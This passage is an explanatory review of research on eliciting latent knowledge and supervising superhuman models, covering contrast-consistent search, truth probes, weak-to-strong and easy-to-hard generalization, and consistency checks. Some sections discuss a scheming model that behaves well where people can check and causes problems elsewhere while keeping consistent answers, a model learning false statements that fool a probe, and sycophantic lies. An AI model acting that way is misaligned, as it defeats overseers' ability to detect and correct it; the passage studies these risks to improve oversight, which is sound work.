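Christiano and colleagues had described this problem a year earlier with the example of the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with sensors and machinery. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good because a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense have worked out that this happened. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the system to report such facts.

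The reporter, the component that answers questions, could be a direct translator, which reports what the system has worked out, or a human simulator, which gives the conclusion a person would draw from the video. Suppose the diamond is gone and a picture of it is taped over the camera. When asked whether the diamond is there, the direct translator gives 0.02 for "yes" and 0.98 for "no", and the human simulator gives the reverse. Both have a CCS loss of 0.0004.

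Christiano and colleagues wanted a strategy that holds up in the worst case, so they would reject a strategy over a single plausible counterexample like this. Burns thought this standard ignored helpful regularities in real networks and preferred to find out by experiment how often the problem arises. Burns also assumed that GPT-n would not try to disguise its internal representations. The argument is therefore about models that know more than people do, but does not cover scheming.

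### Would a superhuman model represent truth?

Burns answered the worry about language by predicting that GPT-n will represent the truth of statements no human can judge in much the same way as earlier models represent the truth of ordinary ones, or that developers will easily be able to make it do so, for example with a suitable prompt. Burns reasoned that GPT-n, given a list of very hard questions with correct answers, should continue the list with correct answers if it knows them. To do this, it has to recognize that the text comes from a reliable source, so it should learn to represent whether statements are true.

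*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) supports the second step. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues first checked whether falsehoods cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles with labeled claims, about 2.1% of the claims that annotators were certain about were false, and two claims from one article were both false about twice as often as if errors were independent. The researchers then trained very small models on sequences containing two facts, which were either both correct or both filled in at random. A model that tracks which kind of sequence it is reading can predict the second fact better. The models memorized the individual facts first and later developed a direction that separated true sequences from false ones, without being trained to.

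In these experiments, however, "true" meant whatever answer was most common in the training data. This definition works for a question like the capital of France, but if nobody has answered a question correctly, the most common answer is wrong or there isn't one. The mechanism explains why models would track reliability, but not why they would track facts that are missing from human text.

How well a probe transfers also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes with correct labels on four models of two to nine billion parameters. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on negated statements and on pairs of facts. It did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities are in a given country, although these used the same kind of geographical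 knowledge. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the models did contain information about the answer, but in a different direction. Similarly, arithmetic probes trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

Judging the deception study takes far more intermediate steps than counting cities. Burns's prediction allows for some help from the developer, and Poulis and colleagues found that asking the model whether a statement was correct made some probes transfer better between arithmetic and simple facts, but it did not solve the problem on harder tasks. Larger models or models that reason in writing before reaching a verdict might do better, but Poulis and colleagues tested neither. Still, their results are evidence against assuming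 that a direction found on easy questions will also work on hard ones.

### Choosing with a few more bits

For the worry about finding the wrong feature, Burns proposed finding all the plausible candidates and then choosing among them. The proposal depends on four hypotheses:

- GPT-n consistently represents only a small number of truth-like features.
- A method like CCS can find all of them.
- One of them is what GPT-n takes to be actually true.
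- Developers can pick that one out without labels.

Choosing one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Burns usually imagined that between one and three bits would remain, which corresponds to two to eight candidates. Even with 1,024 candidates, ten bits would be enough. People might be able to answer ten questions about which feature is which, even though labeling every hard question is impossible.

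Burns reasoned that it would often be useful for GPT-n to have features representing whether a statement is true and whether people think it is true. A feature for whether Bill Gates in particular thinks so would rarely be useful, unless the prompt was about his views.

Consistency alone permits far more candidates than Burns counted, as one reply to him pointed out. Suppose a model stores d unrelated facts, each on its own axis, with each fact's negation at the opposite point. For any assignment of "true" and "false" to the facts, some direction matches the assignment and gives every fact and its negation opposite verdicts. There are 2^d such directions, and choosing one takes d bits, as much information as a complete set of labels. Real models probably don't store facts so separately, and Burns was counting features useful enough for a model to compute, not every direction with a low loss.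 But CCS searches through directions, so it needs something besides consistency to favor the useful ones.

Simulated characters could also raise the number. Shah and colleagues object that consistent answers may reflect a character's beliefs. This objection is more serious if an advanced model represents many characters at once, some of whom could be as capable as the model itself.

Burns suggested finding one feature, then searching for another that also has a low loss but is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar search with labels in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used statements that were true or false in five different ways (by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, and ethically), and added cases in which models lied. They found several orthogonal directions that each separated true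 from false across all the domains, as well as directions that worked in only one.

This result makes an inventory of directions harder to interpret, because several of them may be versions of the same concept, while others may be competing concepts that happen to agree on the test questions. Ying and colleagues could tell general directions from narrow ones because they had labels for every domain. A developer without labels would have a growing list of candidates and couldn't sort them this way.

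Role-play offers a partial test of whether models represent truth separately from what they say. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and used probes to measure how the models represented claims those figures would have believed. A model playing Darwin, for instance, would accept the luminiferous aether. After fine-tuning on a character's answers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model stayed in character almost all the time, but its internal representation of such claims moved only 0.05 toward true, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

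This favors Burns, since it suggests that a character's beliefs need not replace the model's own. Other kinds of training had larger effects. One produced emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples misbehaves much more broadly. After this training, statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved up by 0.28, and the truth direction rotated so far that the researchers trained new probes for the altered models. A feature that a developer identifies before further training may therefore not be the right one afterwards.

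Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on labeled statements whose truth people know. An informed person today would judge those statements correctly, so the probes could be tracking either the truth or what such a person would say. Nearly all research of this kind has the same limit.

Burns proposed distinguishing GPT-n's view from the human view by using questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The feature for "what a human would say" should be close to 50/50 on these questions because people don't know the answers, while the feature for GPT-n's own view should assign a high probability to one answer.

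As another reply noted, people are often confident when they are wrong, and a good simulation of them would be too. Anyone fooled by the SmartVault's camera would be sure the diamond was safe. Burns answered that for this step developers can choose questions that people know they can't answer. The critic agreed that this might work. It seems to be the strongest part of the proposal, because it turns human ignorance into a usable signal. However, it eliminates only candidates that are as ignorant as people, and not a simulated superhuman character, which would also be confident.

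Burns discussed one candidate of that sort, "what a misaligned AI would say". If developers had both this feature and GPT-n's real view, but didn't know which was which, they could look at the statements on which the two disagree. A simulated liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so its internal state should predict the disagreements better than the honest one does. Ying and colleagues report that models represent sycophantic lies, but largely in a different direction from other falsehoods. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth were barely better than chance at detecting these lies, at around 0.55. Probes trained on examples of the lies did very well, so lying seems to leave a trace, but the researchers needed labels to find it.

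Even a probe that found the right feature might stop tracking truth once it was used in training. If developers rewarded a model whenever the probe called its statements true, the model could learn to make false statements that the probe calls true. Burns agreed that the proposal as it stood was not robust enough for this, but thought that a superhuman system that answered questions truthfully would be major progress even if nobody optimized against the probe. In that narrower role, the probe would let developers read off what a model knows, but it would not be the main training method, and they would still need some way to train the model on what they learned.

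### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, first author of the report on eliciting latent knowledge, shared much of Burns's optimism but thought the contrast between supervised and unsupervised methods was overstated. Label-free methods mostly work when a model represents truth simply enough, and in that case ordinary supervised methods should work too.

The reason is that training can favor simple solutions. Suppose a developer trains a reporter to minimize

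label errors + λ × complexity

where λ sets how much complexity counts against a solution. Correct labels don't separate a direct translator from a human simulator, so the simpler one wins. If truth is a single direction in the activations, the direct translator is very simple, while the human simulator has to model a person's reasoning. The developer then gets honest answers from labels on easy questions, without any consistency loss.

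The human simulator may be simpler, and in that case consistency may not help either, because its answers also fit together. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* consider cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating the model's knowledge. One proposed remedy was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the model's internal state, because a simulator that relies only on the video would ignore most of that state. But a simulator could pass this test while still ignoring the model's knowledge, by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the answers that fit the video.

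Under Christiano's argument, label-free training has a clear advantage in one case, when the labels contain systematic human errors. Those errors favor the human simulator, so truth has to be simpler by enough to outweigh them. CCS has no labels to match, so it doesn't have this bias. This isn't a reason to discard labels that developers know to be correct. Christiano thought that adding any available labels could only make a method more likely to work, and that the label-free approach was mostly helpful for validation.

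Christiano also read the 2022 results more cautiously. He expected a model to have clean internal features close to the answers it is about to give, so he did not find it surprising that CCS could match the accuracy of those answers. He considered the size of its improvement over them more informative, and estimated that CCS closed about half of the gap between the model's answers and the supervised probe. The published averages give 24%, or 40% if the starting point is the models' uncorrected answers. The supervised probe may also have learned what each task was asking for, as well as which answers were true, so part of the remaining gap might be unrelated to latent knowledge.

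Burns replied that simplicity was only part of the idea. The aim was to combine enough properties of truth that only one feature has all of them, and Burns doubted that human oversight would help much with this. The probe could also be nonlinear, since a small neural network had performed similarly in preliminary tests, though less reliably. Burns had been surprised that anyone could find such a feature from unlabeled activations.

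Burns and Christiano gave fairly similar odds. Burns put the probability that GPT-n would represent truth in the relevant way at 75% to 80%, mostly from the possibility that developers could easily modify the model to make it do so. Christiano thought it more likely than not that, at least for some time past human level, reporting the truth would be simpler for a model than working out which answer minimizes its training loss. Burns guessed that this meant about 60%. The two figures are for slightly different claims, and both concern what goes on inside the model, not whether developers could find the right feature without labels.

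## The case for combining it with weak or easy labels

Christiano advises using whatever labels are available. A developer who has some labels should train on both labels and consistency, because they supply different information. Labels show which concept the developer wants, and unlabeled hard examples show how the model applies that concept where the labels are wrong or missing.

### What each signal contributes

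CCS cannot tell a consistent set of answers from its reverse, and it may pick out a feature unrelated to truth. A modest number of labels helps with both problems. If the developer labels fifty old studies as sound or unsound, a feature such as "the abstract is long" will match only about half of the labels, and the reverse of soundness will match almost none. Labels that are wrong a fifth of the time could still help, because soundness would match them much better than an irrelevant feature would.

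Labels are less useful on hard cases because people have not judged some studies and have misjudged others. The model may still classify those studies consistently. If it classifies a study as unsound however the developer words the question, the developer learns how the model extends the concept. The developer can repeat this test on every available unlabeled study.

So the middle view can work without accurate labels on hard cases, as long as the labels are right often enough to pick out the intended concept and that concept is more natural for the model than its rivals. The second condition is demanding. "What the specialists would say" fits the specialists' labels better than soundness does and is about as consistent, so combining labels with consistency does not rule it out.

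### A shared error cannot be outvoted

Suppose specialists judge 100 studies and get 80 right. The other 20 are large studies with a hidden flaw. The specialists trust large samples, so they call all 20 sound. Each label is a probability of soundness, 0.9 for "sound" and 0.1 for "unsound". A student model that copies the labels will score 80%.

Instead, the developer trains the student toward a weighted average of the label and the student's own verdict, with weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The verdict is rounded to 1 for "sound" or 0 for "unsound". For one of the flawed large studies, the student gives a probability of 0.1 that it is sound and, when asked separately, 0.9 that it is unsound. These answers are consistent because they sum to 1, and the rounded verdict is 0. The label is 0.9, so the training target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. Because the target is below 0.5, the student learns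 to call the study unsound, contrary to the label.

| Study | Label | Student's verdict | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and sound | 0.9 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Small and flawed | 0.1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Large and flawed, student sees the flaw | 0.9 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Large and flawed, student misses the flaw | 0.9 | 1 | 0.975 |

If the student sees the flaw in all 20 large studies and agrees with the 80 correct labels, it can reach 100% without being given a correct label for any of the 20. The 80 correct labels still matter because they establish that the question is about soundness.

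In the last row, the student has picked up the specialists' trust in large samples, perhaps from the scientific writing in its pretraining data. Its answers are just as consistent as before, but now they agree with the wrong label. Accuracy stays at 80%, and the target rises from 0.9 to 0.975, so training makes the student more confident in the mistake than the specialists were. The developer sees no contradiction that might serve as a warning.

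The student's verdict can override a label of 0.9 only if it has more than four ninths of the weight, but with that much weight it can also override correct labels. For example, if the student's verdict had a weight of 0.75 and it mistakenly judged a small flawed study to be sound, the target would be 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.775, despite the correct label of 0.1. Combining the signals helps only if the student is right more often than the labels when they disagree, and the developer can't check this directly on hard cases.

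*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied how often models share mistakes. Two unrelated models with 90% accuracy will both be right on about 81% of questions by chance, so the paper measured agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce. Across 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students, the students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. The supervisors in the study were models, so this is indirect evidence about human supervisors, but models trained on human writing could easily pick up human errors too.

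Some theory points the same way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality of the form

student error ≤ teacher error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit measures how far the student departs from the teacher's labels, and ε is a remainder that can cancel the gain. A student that shares all of its teacher's errors has no useful misfit, so the inequality promises no improvement. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyzes teachers and unlabeled data that both carry systematic biases. It finds that the student can then fail to improve on its teacher, and proposes a remedy.

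### The 2023 weak-to-strong experiments

Burns and colleagues tested their small-model analogy on three types of task, using models whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. For the language tasks, they converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, into yes-or-no questions. The chess task was to find the best move in a puzzle, and the reward modeling task was to predict which of two assistant responses people preferred.

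Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR from weak labels alone | Extra step that helped most | Labels used in the extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss | None in the added term |
| Chess | Near zero for the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Training through models of intermediate size | Each model's labels for the next |
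| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Fine-tuning on the text of the responses | None |

Reward modeling is the closest of these tasks to the way developers train assistants, so its low score was the most discouraging result for RLHF.

The confidence loss follows the averaging rule in the example. It adds a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the weak labels:

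loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, weak label) + α × CE(student, student's rounded verdict)

CE stands for cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student puts less probability on the target. Together, the two penalties equal one penalty against a blended target, (1 − α) × weak label + α × rounded verdict. The weight α rises from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the labels have the most influence at the start.

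With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues say the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, although its supervisor was a GPT-2-level model. Smaller students did slightly worse with the term than without it.

The added term uses no labels for individual questions, but it does use outside information about the share of questions whose answer is "yes". The team had balanced the datasets, so they rounded the student's answers using a cutoff that counted exactly half of each batch as "yes". This cutoff mattered in only a few settings. A developer judging real studies would not know what share of them are sound, and might have to estimate it from the same weak labels that the method is meant to correct.

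The other label-free step is meant to make the desired concept more salient in the model's internal representation. Before the reward modeling task, the team trained the student to predict the text of all the responses, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have picked up a little information that a truly weak supervisor could not have provided.

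Training on weak labels also seems to increase salience. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on the original student and 78% on the student after it had trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. The weak labels had made the right answers easier to find inside the model, even though its outputs still contained the supervisor's errors. This suggests another way to combine the signals, using weak labels to make a concept more salient and then a simple probe to find it. Researchers tested some hybrid probes in 2026.

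None of this shows that consistency in the narrower sense helps, because the confidence term compares the student's answer with a rounded copy of itself, whereas CCS compares a statement with its negation. Burns and colleagues also tried a consistency term that penalized students for changing their answers when a question was rephrased, and found no improvement on a selection of language tasks. The test was preliminary and not carefully tuned, so it is weak evidence against the idea.

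The most worrying result came from an experiment that made copying easy by adding the weak supervisor's answer to every question and asking the student what it thought. PGR from weak labels alone fell from around 20% to 0.2%. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 80% to about 5%, though a few tasks did better. A superhuman model may be able to predict its supervisors' answers without being told them, so this artificial setup may be closer to the real problem than the main experiments are.

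Another weakness in the analogy is that pretrained language models have already read human answers to similar questions. An image experiment was more reassuring on this point. The students were vision models that had learned from images without classification labels. The supervisor, an older network called AlexNet, classified 56.6% of images correctly. One student trained on its labels reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%. Weak labels can therefore elicit knowledge that a model has never seen expressed as an answer.

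### Adding a few correct labels

Since 2025, researchers have tested combining label-free and labeled training on mathematics problems, where a developer can get correct labels for a small share of the training data. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several solutions to each problem and earns a reward for each one whose final answer matches the known answer. Label-free versions often reward the most common answer instead. If five of eight attempts give 12 and three give the correct answer, 15, this reward pushes the model toward 12, and the next round will probably produce a larger majority for 12.

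Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, used labeled problems to decide which majority answers to trust on unlabeled ones. During training, they tracked the share of correct attempts on each labeled problem and the share of attempts that matched the majority answer on each unlabeled problem. After a warm-up on labeled problems alone, they trained only on the unlabeled problems whose curves resembled those of the labeled ones. The idea is that real learning has a typical pattern over time, which a growing false consensus may not follow.

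They trained a 7-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Two of the figures below follow from the differences they report:

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled problems, best label-free method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labeled problems | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, simply mixed | 40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, with selection | 42.6% |

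Training on 1,000 correct labels worked slightly better than training on 45,000 unlabeled problems. Including a label-free reward added only 0.6 points, and most of the benefit came from using the labels to choose among the model's own answers. With 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled problems, the method beat training on correct labels for all 45,000.

Similar methods have since produced similar results. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) assessed the model's self-generated rewards by comparing its internal features with those of correct and incorrect solutions to labeled problems, and surpassed fully supervised training with a tenth of the labels. *DE-Venus* (2026) compares seven methods that use few or no labels, and its best result with 10% of the labels also beats the fully supervised baseline.

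Labels seem to help with stability as well as accuracy, though they are not always better than their substitutes. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a combination of two rewards that used no correct answers reached 40.71% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 30.48% for rewards based on correct answers. But label-free training could collapse after its peak, with accuracy falling while the measured reward stayed high. Adding correct answers kept training steadier.

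This is the best evidence for combining the signals, but the conditions were favorable: the labels were correct, and the labeled problems were similar to the unlabeled ones. A developer with only the specialists' verdicts on the deception study has neither advantage. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a less favorable case, in which a developer mixes weak labels on the target task with data from a related source. If both are biased, in general no mixture will converge on the right answer, however much data there is.

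### Labels from easy tasks

Instead of accepting flawed labels on hard tasks, a developer can use reliable labels on easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions, measured after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no extra training. If a model scores 50% before training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training, it has recovered 80% of the gap. PGR uses the weak supervisor's score as its baseline, so it can be positive even when training makes a strong model worse. In some of the 2023 chess experiments, students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same models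 with no extra training.

Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions, ranging from grade-school science to college-level science and mathematics. They defined difficulty mainly in human terms, such as grade level or number of reasoning steps. With eight to ten easy examples in its prompt, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model recovered 70% to 100% of the gap. On college questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples, so the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew.

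They also simulated labeling errors. When 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong, training on the easy ones gave better results, even on hard test questions. They suggest that easy examples prompt the model to answer truthfully, and that its representation of truth doesn't depend much on difficulty. If so, the labels mostly elicit knowledge the model already has, as the middle view requires. However, all the hard questions had known answers, and the model may have seen some in pretraining.

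Other results are less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles labeled with the correct answers. The models improved on average, and often on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, or slightly worse.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, ranked questions from six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had performed on them, and divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty. They trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on one level at a time and tested them on the others. The gains were largest at neighboring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the model did worse than it had before this training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, models trained on the easiest level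 did well on nearby levels, but their performance fell quickly in the harder half.

The two studies differ partly because they define difficulty differently. Kordi and colleagues found that how hard a question is for people has little relation to how hard it is for models. Hase's easy examples therefore probably included many questions that models find hard, which may be why they transferred so well. Human difficulty is the more relevant measure for oversight, since it determines which tasks people can label. But if the questions that are too hard for people to judge are also unusually hard for the model, the results of Kordi and colleagues may be the better guide.

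The training method also matters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies student models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own attempts. Students trained on grade-school problems scored within two points of those trained on very hard ones, and a varied mixture generally did better than either. The teacher can give detailed feedback on every attempt, but people could not do this for work beyond their understanding.

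### How weak and easy labels fail

Weak and easy labels can both lead a model to the wrong concept, but for different reasons. Weak labels, such as flawed verdicts on hard studies, favor a human simulator, so collecting more of them makes the wrong concept look even better.

Reliable verdicts on easy studies fit a human simulator and a direct translator equally well, so adding more of them won't favor the wrong concept or rule it out. How the model behaves on the deception study will depend on which concept it happened to learn.

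Label-free signals can therefore be weaker when combined with easy labels, because they only have to favor the right concept over others that fit those labels equally well, rather than outweigh evidence for the wrong concept, as they must with weak labels. A developer could penalize both errors on easy labels and inconsistency on hard unlabeled examples, but this can favor the right concept only if the wrong one is less consistent on the hard examples. Anthropic expects easy labels to be especially useful where oversight of hard tasks is systematically wrong, and calls for more work that combines easy-to-hard with weak-to-strong generalization.

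Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, developed one such combination. Using questions with known answers, they trained a small network to predict from a weak teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer was correct. They then applied the network to different questions, kept the weak labels it rated most likely to be correct, and trained a stronger student on those. They gave the student no ground-truth labels for the new questions.

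In one test, a 1-billion-parameter teacher labeled general-knowledge questions for a student with 13 billion. The table shows how much of the benefit of training on correct labels the student recovered:

| How the researchers chose the weak labels | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| At random | 12.2% |
| The teacher's confidence | 17.6% |
| Agreement between two weak teachers | 39.2% |
| The trained network | 95.9% |

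The label-free signals, confidence and agreement, both helped, but much less than a network trained with labels to recognize correct answers from the teacher's internal states. The gap was unusually wide for this pair of models. In another test, the network learned from one set of mathematics problems and selected labels on a harder set. The teacher scored only 4.27% on the student's test problems, yet the student recovered 92.5%. With randomly chosen labels it recovered 72.5%, so much of the improvement did not depend on selecting the labels well.

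### Training on hard fields that people can check

Ansh questions the assumption that tasks people can't judge are always harder than tasks they can. Designing secure cryptographic protocols may be as difficult as alignment research, but people have spent far more time on cryptography and know more about how to evaluate it. A developer could train a model on demanding cryptography work with strong human supervision, instead of on easy alignment questions, and hope the model transfers what it learns to alignment. Ansh expects this kind of transfer to be easier than transfer from easy tasks to hard ones, and probably enough to solve most of the problems in making the first transformative AI systems safe. More capable systems would eventually need both kinds of transfer.

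The proposal avoids the weaknesses of the other two kinds of label. People can check the answers, so the labels should contain few systematic errors, and the tasks are hard enough that the model has to use its full ability. But the model could learn something specific to the field. In cryptography, for instance, it might learn that "sound" means "has survived years of attacks by experts", which wouldn't help it judge a new alignment study.

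Evidence on transfer of this kind is limited and mostly unfavorable. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), models trained on small problems improved on larger ones in the same format, but had more trouble when the same kind of problem appeared in a different format. A two-stage training program helped considerably. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that their network transferred well between sets of multiple-choice questions, but less well from multiple-choice questions to chess. Both results involve changes in the form of a task, so they may be weak evidence about transfer between two research fields that both involve reading papers and looking for flaws. Ansh also has similar fields in mind, and finds transfer from cryptography to another part of computer science more plausible than transfer to population ethics.

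Label-free signals could help this plan in two ways. First, the developer could measure how often consistent answers are correct in cryptography, and use the result to decide how much weight to give consistency in alignment. The right weight might be different there, but the developer would at least start from evidence. Second, the developer could look for signs that transfer has failed. If rewording the question changes the model's verdicts on alignment studies but not on cryptographic proofs, the model probably hasn't carried over a stable concept.

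The same signals could show where a few more human labels would be most useful. A commenter on Ansh's post suggests that when a strong model has several theories of what its supervisor wants, it should devise test cases that distinguish between them and are simple enough for the supervisor to label well. For the deception study, the model might invent a very large experiment with an obvious flaw. Specialists would call it unsound, which would count against the theory that they simply want large samples. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies a related idea to mathematics by choosing which unlabeled problems are worth paying someone to answer and using the model's own answers for the rest.

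All of this assumes that the model isn't scheming. Ansh notes that a scheming model could probably tell the fields apart, behave well in the ones people can check, and cause problems in the others. It could also keep its answers consistent in both, so people couldn't detect the difference from its record in cryptography or the consistency of its alignment verdicts.

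## The case for using consistency as a check

The cautious view of label-free supervision is that developers should leave consistency out of training and use it only to look for errors. In the modest version, a consistency check is an extra test that takes few resources and finds some of a model's mistakes. In the ambitious version, a developer applies so many different checks that no existing model could pass them all while lying.

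### Christiano's remark on validation

In the 2022 exchange with Burns, Christiano described label-free methods as mostly useful for validation, or testing whether training has succeeded. If a method performs well only when it has the labels, the developer should probably assume it has overfitted, or learned quirks of those labels instead of the concept behind them.

Christiano wasn't sure which signal to use for training and which for validation. A developer could train on consistency and validate with labels, for example by running a label-free method on the thousand old studies and comparing its verdicts with the known outcomes. The outcomes would be fresh evidence because training never used them. But they cover only questions that people can now answer, so a human simulator would score as well as a direct translator.

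Conversely, the developer could train a probe on the known outcomes and then check whether its verdicts on disputed studies are consistent with one another. This test works on the deception study itself, which has no outcome to compare the probe's verdict with.

Burns agreed that label-free methods would mostly help with validation, but doubted that consistency could validate a supervised probe. Burns thought it would add little information to learn that such a probe was consistent in the ways people can check.

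Whether Burns is right depends on how often a probe that tracks something other than soundness would pass the check. Suppose the developer thinks a probe is equally likely to track soundness or something else, and a probe that tracks soundness would pass 95% of the time. If the alternative is an irrelevant feature that would pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the probe tracks soundness from 50% to 90%. If the alternative is "what the specialists would say", which might pass 90% of the time, a pass raises it only to 51%.

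A consistency check can rule out crude failures but is nearly useless against a human simulator. Christiano was less worried about this than Burns's reply might suggest, because he expected stricter checks to rule out everything except the truth and answers calculated to look true. He thought a linear probe would be too simple to produce such calculated answers.

### What a violation proves

Suppose a model gives the deception study a probability of 0.7 of being sound and 0.5 of being unsound, which sum to 1.2. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures such contradictions by treating the probabilities as prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Here, someone could sell the model one ticket for $0.70 that pays $1 if the study is sound, and another for $0.50 that pays $1 if it is unsound. The seller collects $1.20 and pays out exactly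 $1, for a guaranteed profit of $0.20, or $0.10 per ticket.

This profit also equals the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, where a correction's size is the largest change to any one answer. Here the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, so each answer moves by 0.1.

The correction is a guaranteed improvement, but a small one. The Brier score measures it by squaring the difference between each probability and what turned out to be true, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better:

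| | Original pair (0.7 and 0.5) | Corrected pair (0.6 and 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| The result is sound | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| The result is unsound | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The corrected pair scores better by 0.02 either way. But if the result is sound, the correction has moved the first answer from 0.7 to 0.6, further from the truth. The violation proves that there is an error, but it doesn't show which answer contains most of it, or whether the model lied, reasoned badly or misread a question.

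Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, since answers of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent even if the result is unsound. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% and is still perfectly coherent. The size of a violation is only a lower limit on how wrong the answers are, and that limit can be zero even when the error is very large.

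### Tests from 2023 to 2026

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. In a position with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Yet for 0.6% of such positions, Leela's evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). An amateur who would lose every game to Leela could therefore prove that some of its evaluations were wrong. Fluri and colleagues also found that the probabilities GPT-4 gave for an event and its negation often did not add up to 1.

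Frontier models now pass the simplest checks almost every time, so researchers have moved on to harder ones. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven models obey the law of total probability when part of the situation is hidden. In one problem, news sources of uncertain reliability disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Potash asked each model directly for the probability of closure. In separate conversations, Potash asked how likely one source was to be careful, and how likely closure would be if it were careful or careless. The separate answers imply a probability of closure, and a coherent model's direct answer should match it. For this problem, the correct figures are

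0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

where the source has a 25.8% chance of being careful, and closure has a probability of 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is careless.

Because Potash generated the problems from known probabilities, the study could measure accuracy as well as consistency. The table gives both in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p). Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. A gap above 0.5 counts as large.

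| Model | Mean gap between direct and implied answers | Mean error of direct answer | Large gaps, out of 130 | Share of large gaps where the implied answer was closer to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 | 2 | Too few to tell |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 4 | Too few to tell |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 | 16 | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 20 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 | 25 | 64% |
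| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 26 | 50% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 32 | 28% |

These results support the modest claim that consistency can serve as a check. Within every model, errors tended to be larger when the gap between the two answers was larger (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Direct answers with a large gap were two to five times as far from the truth as those with almost none. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth, but a developer without labels could still use the gap as a warning.

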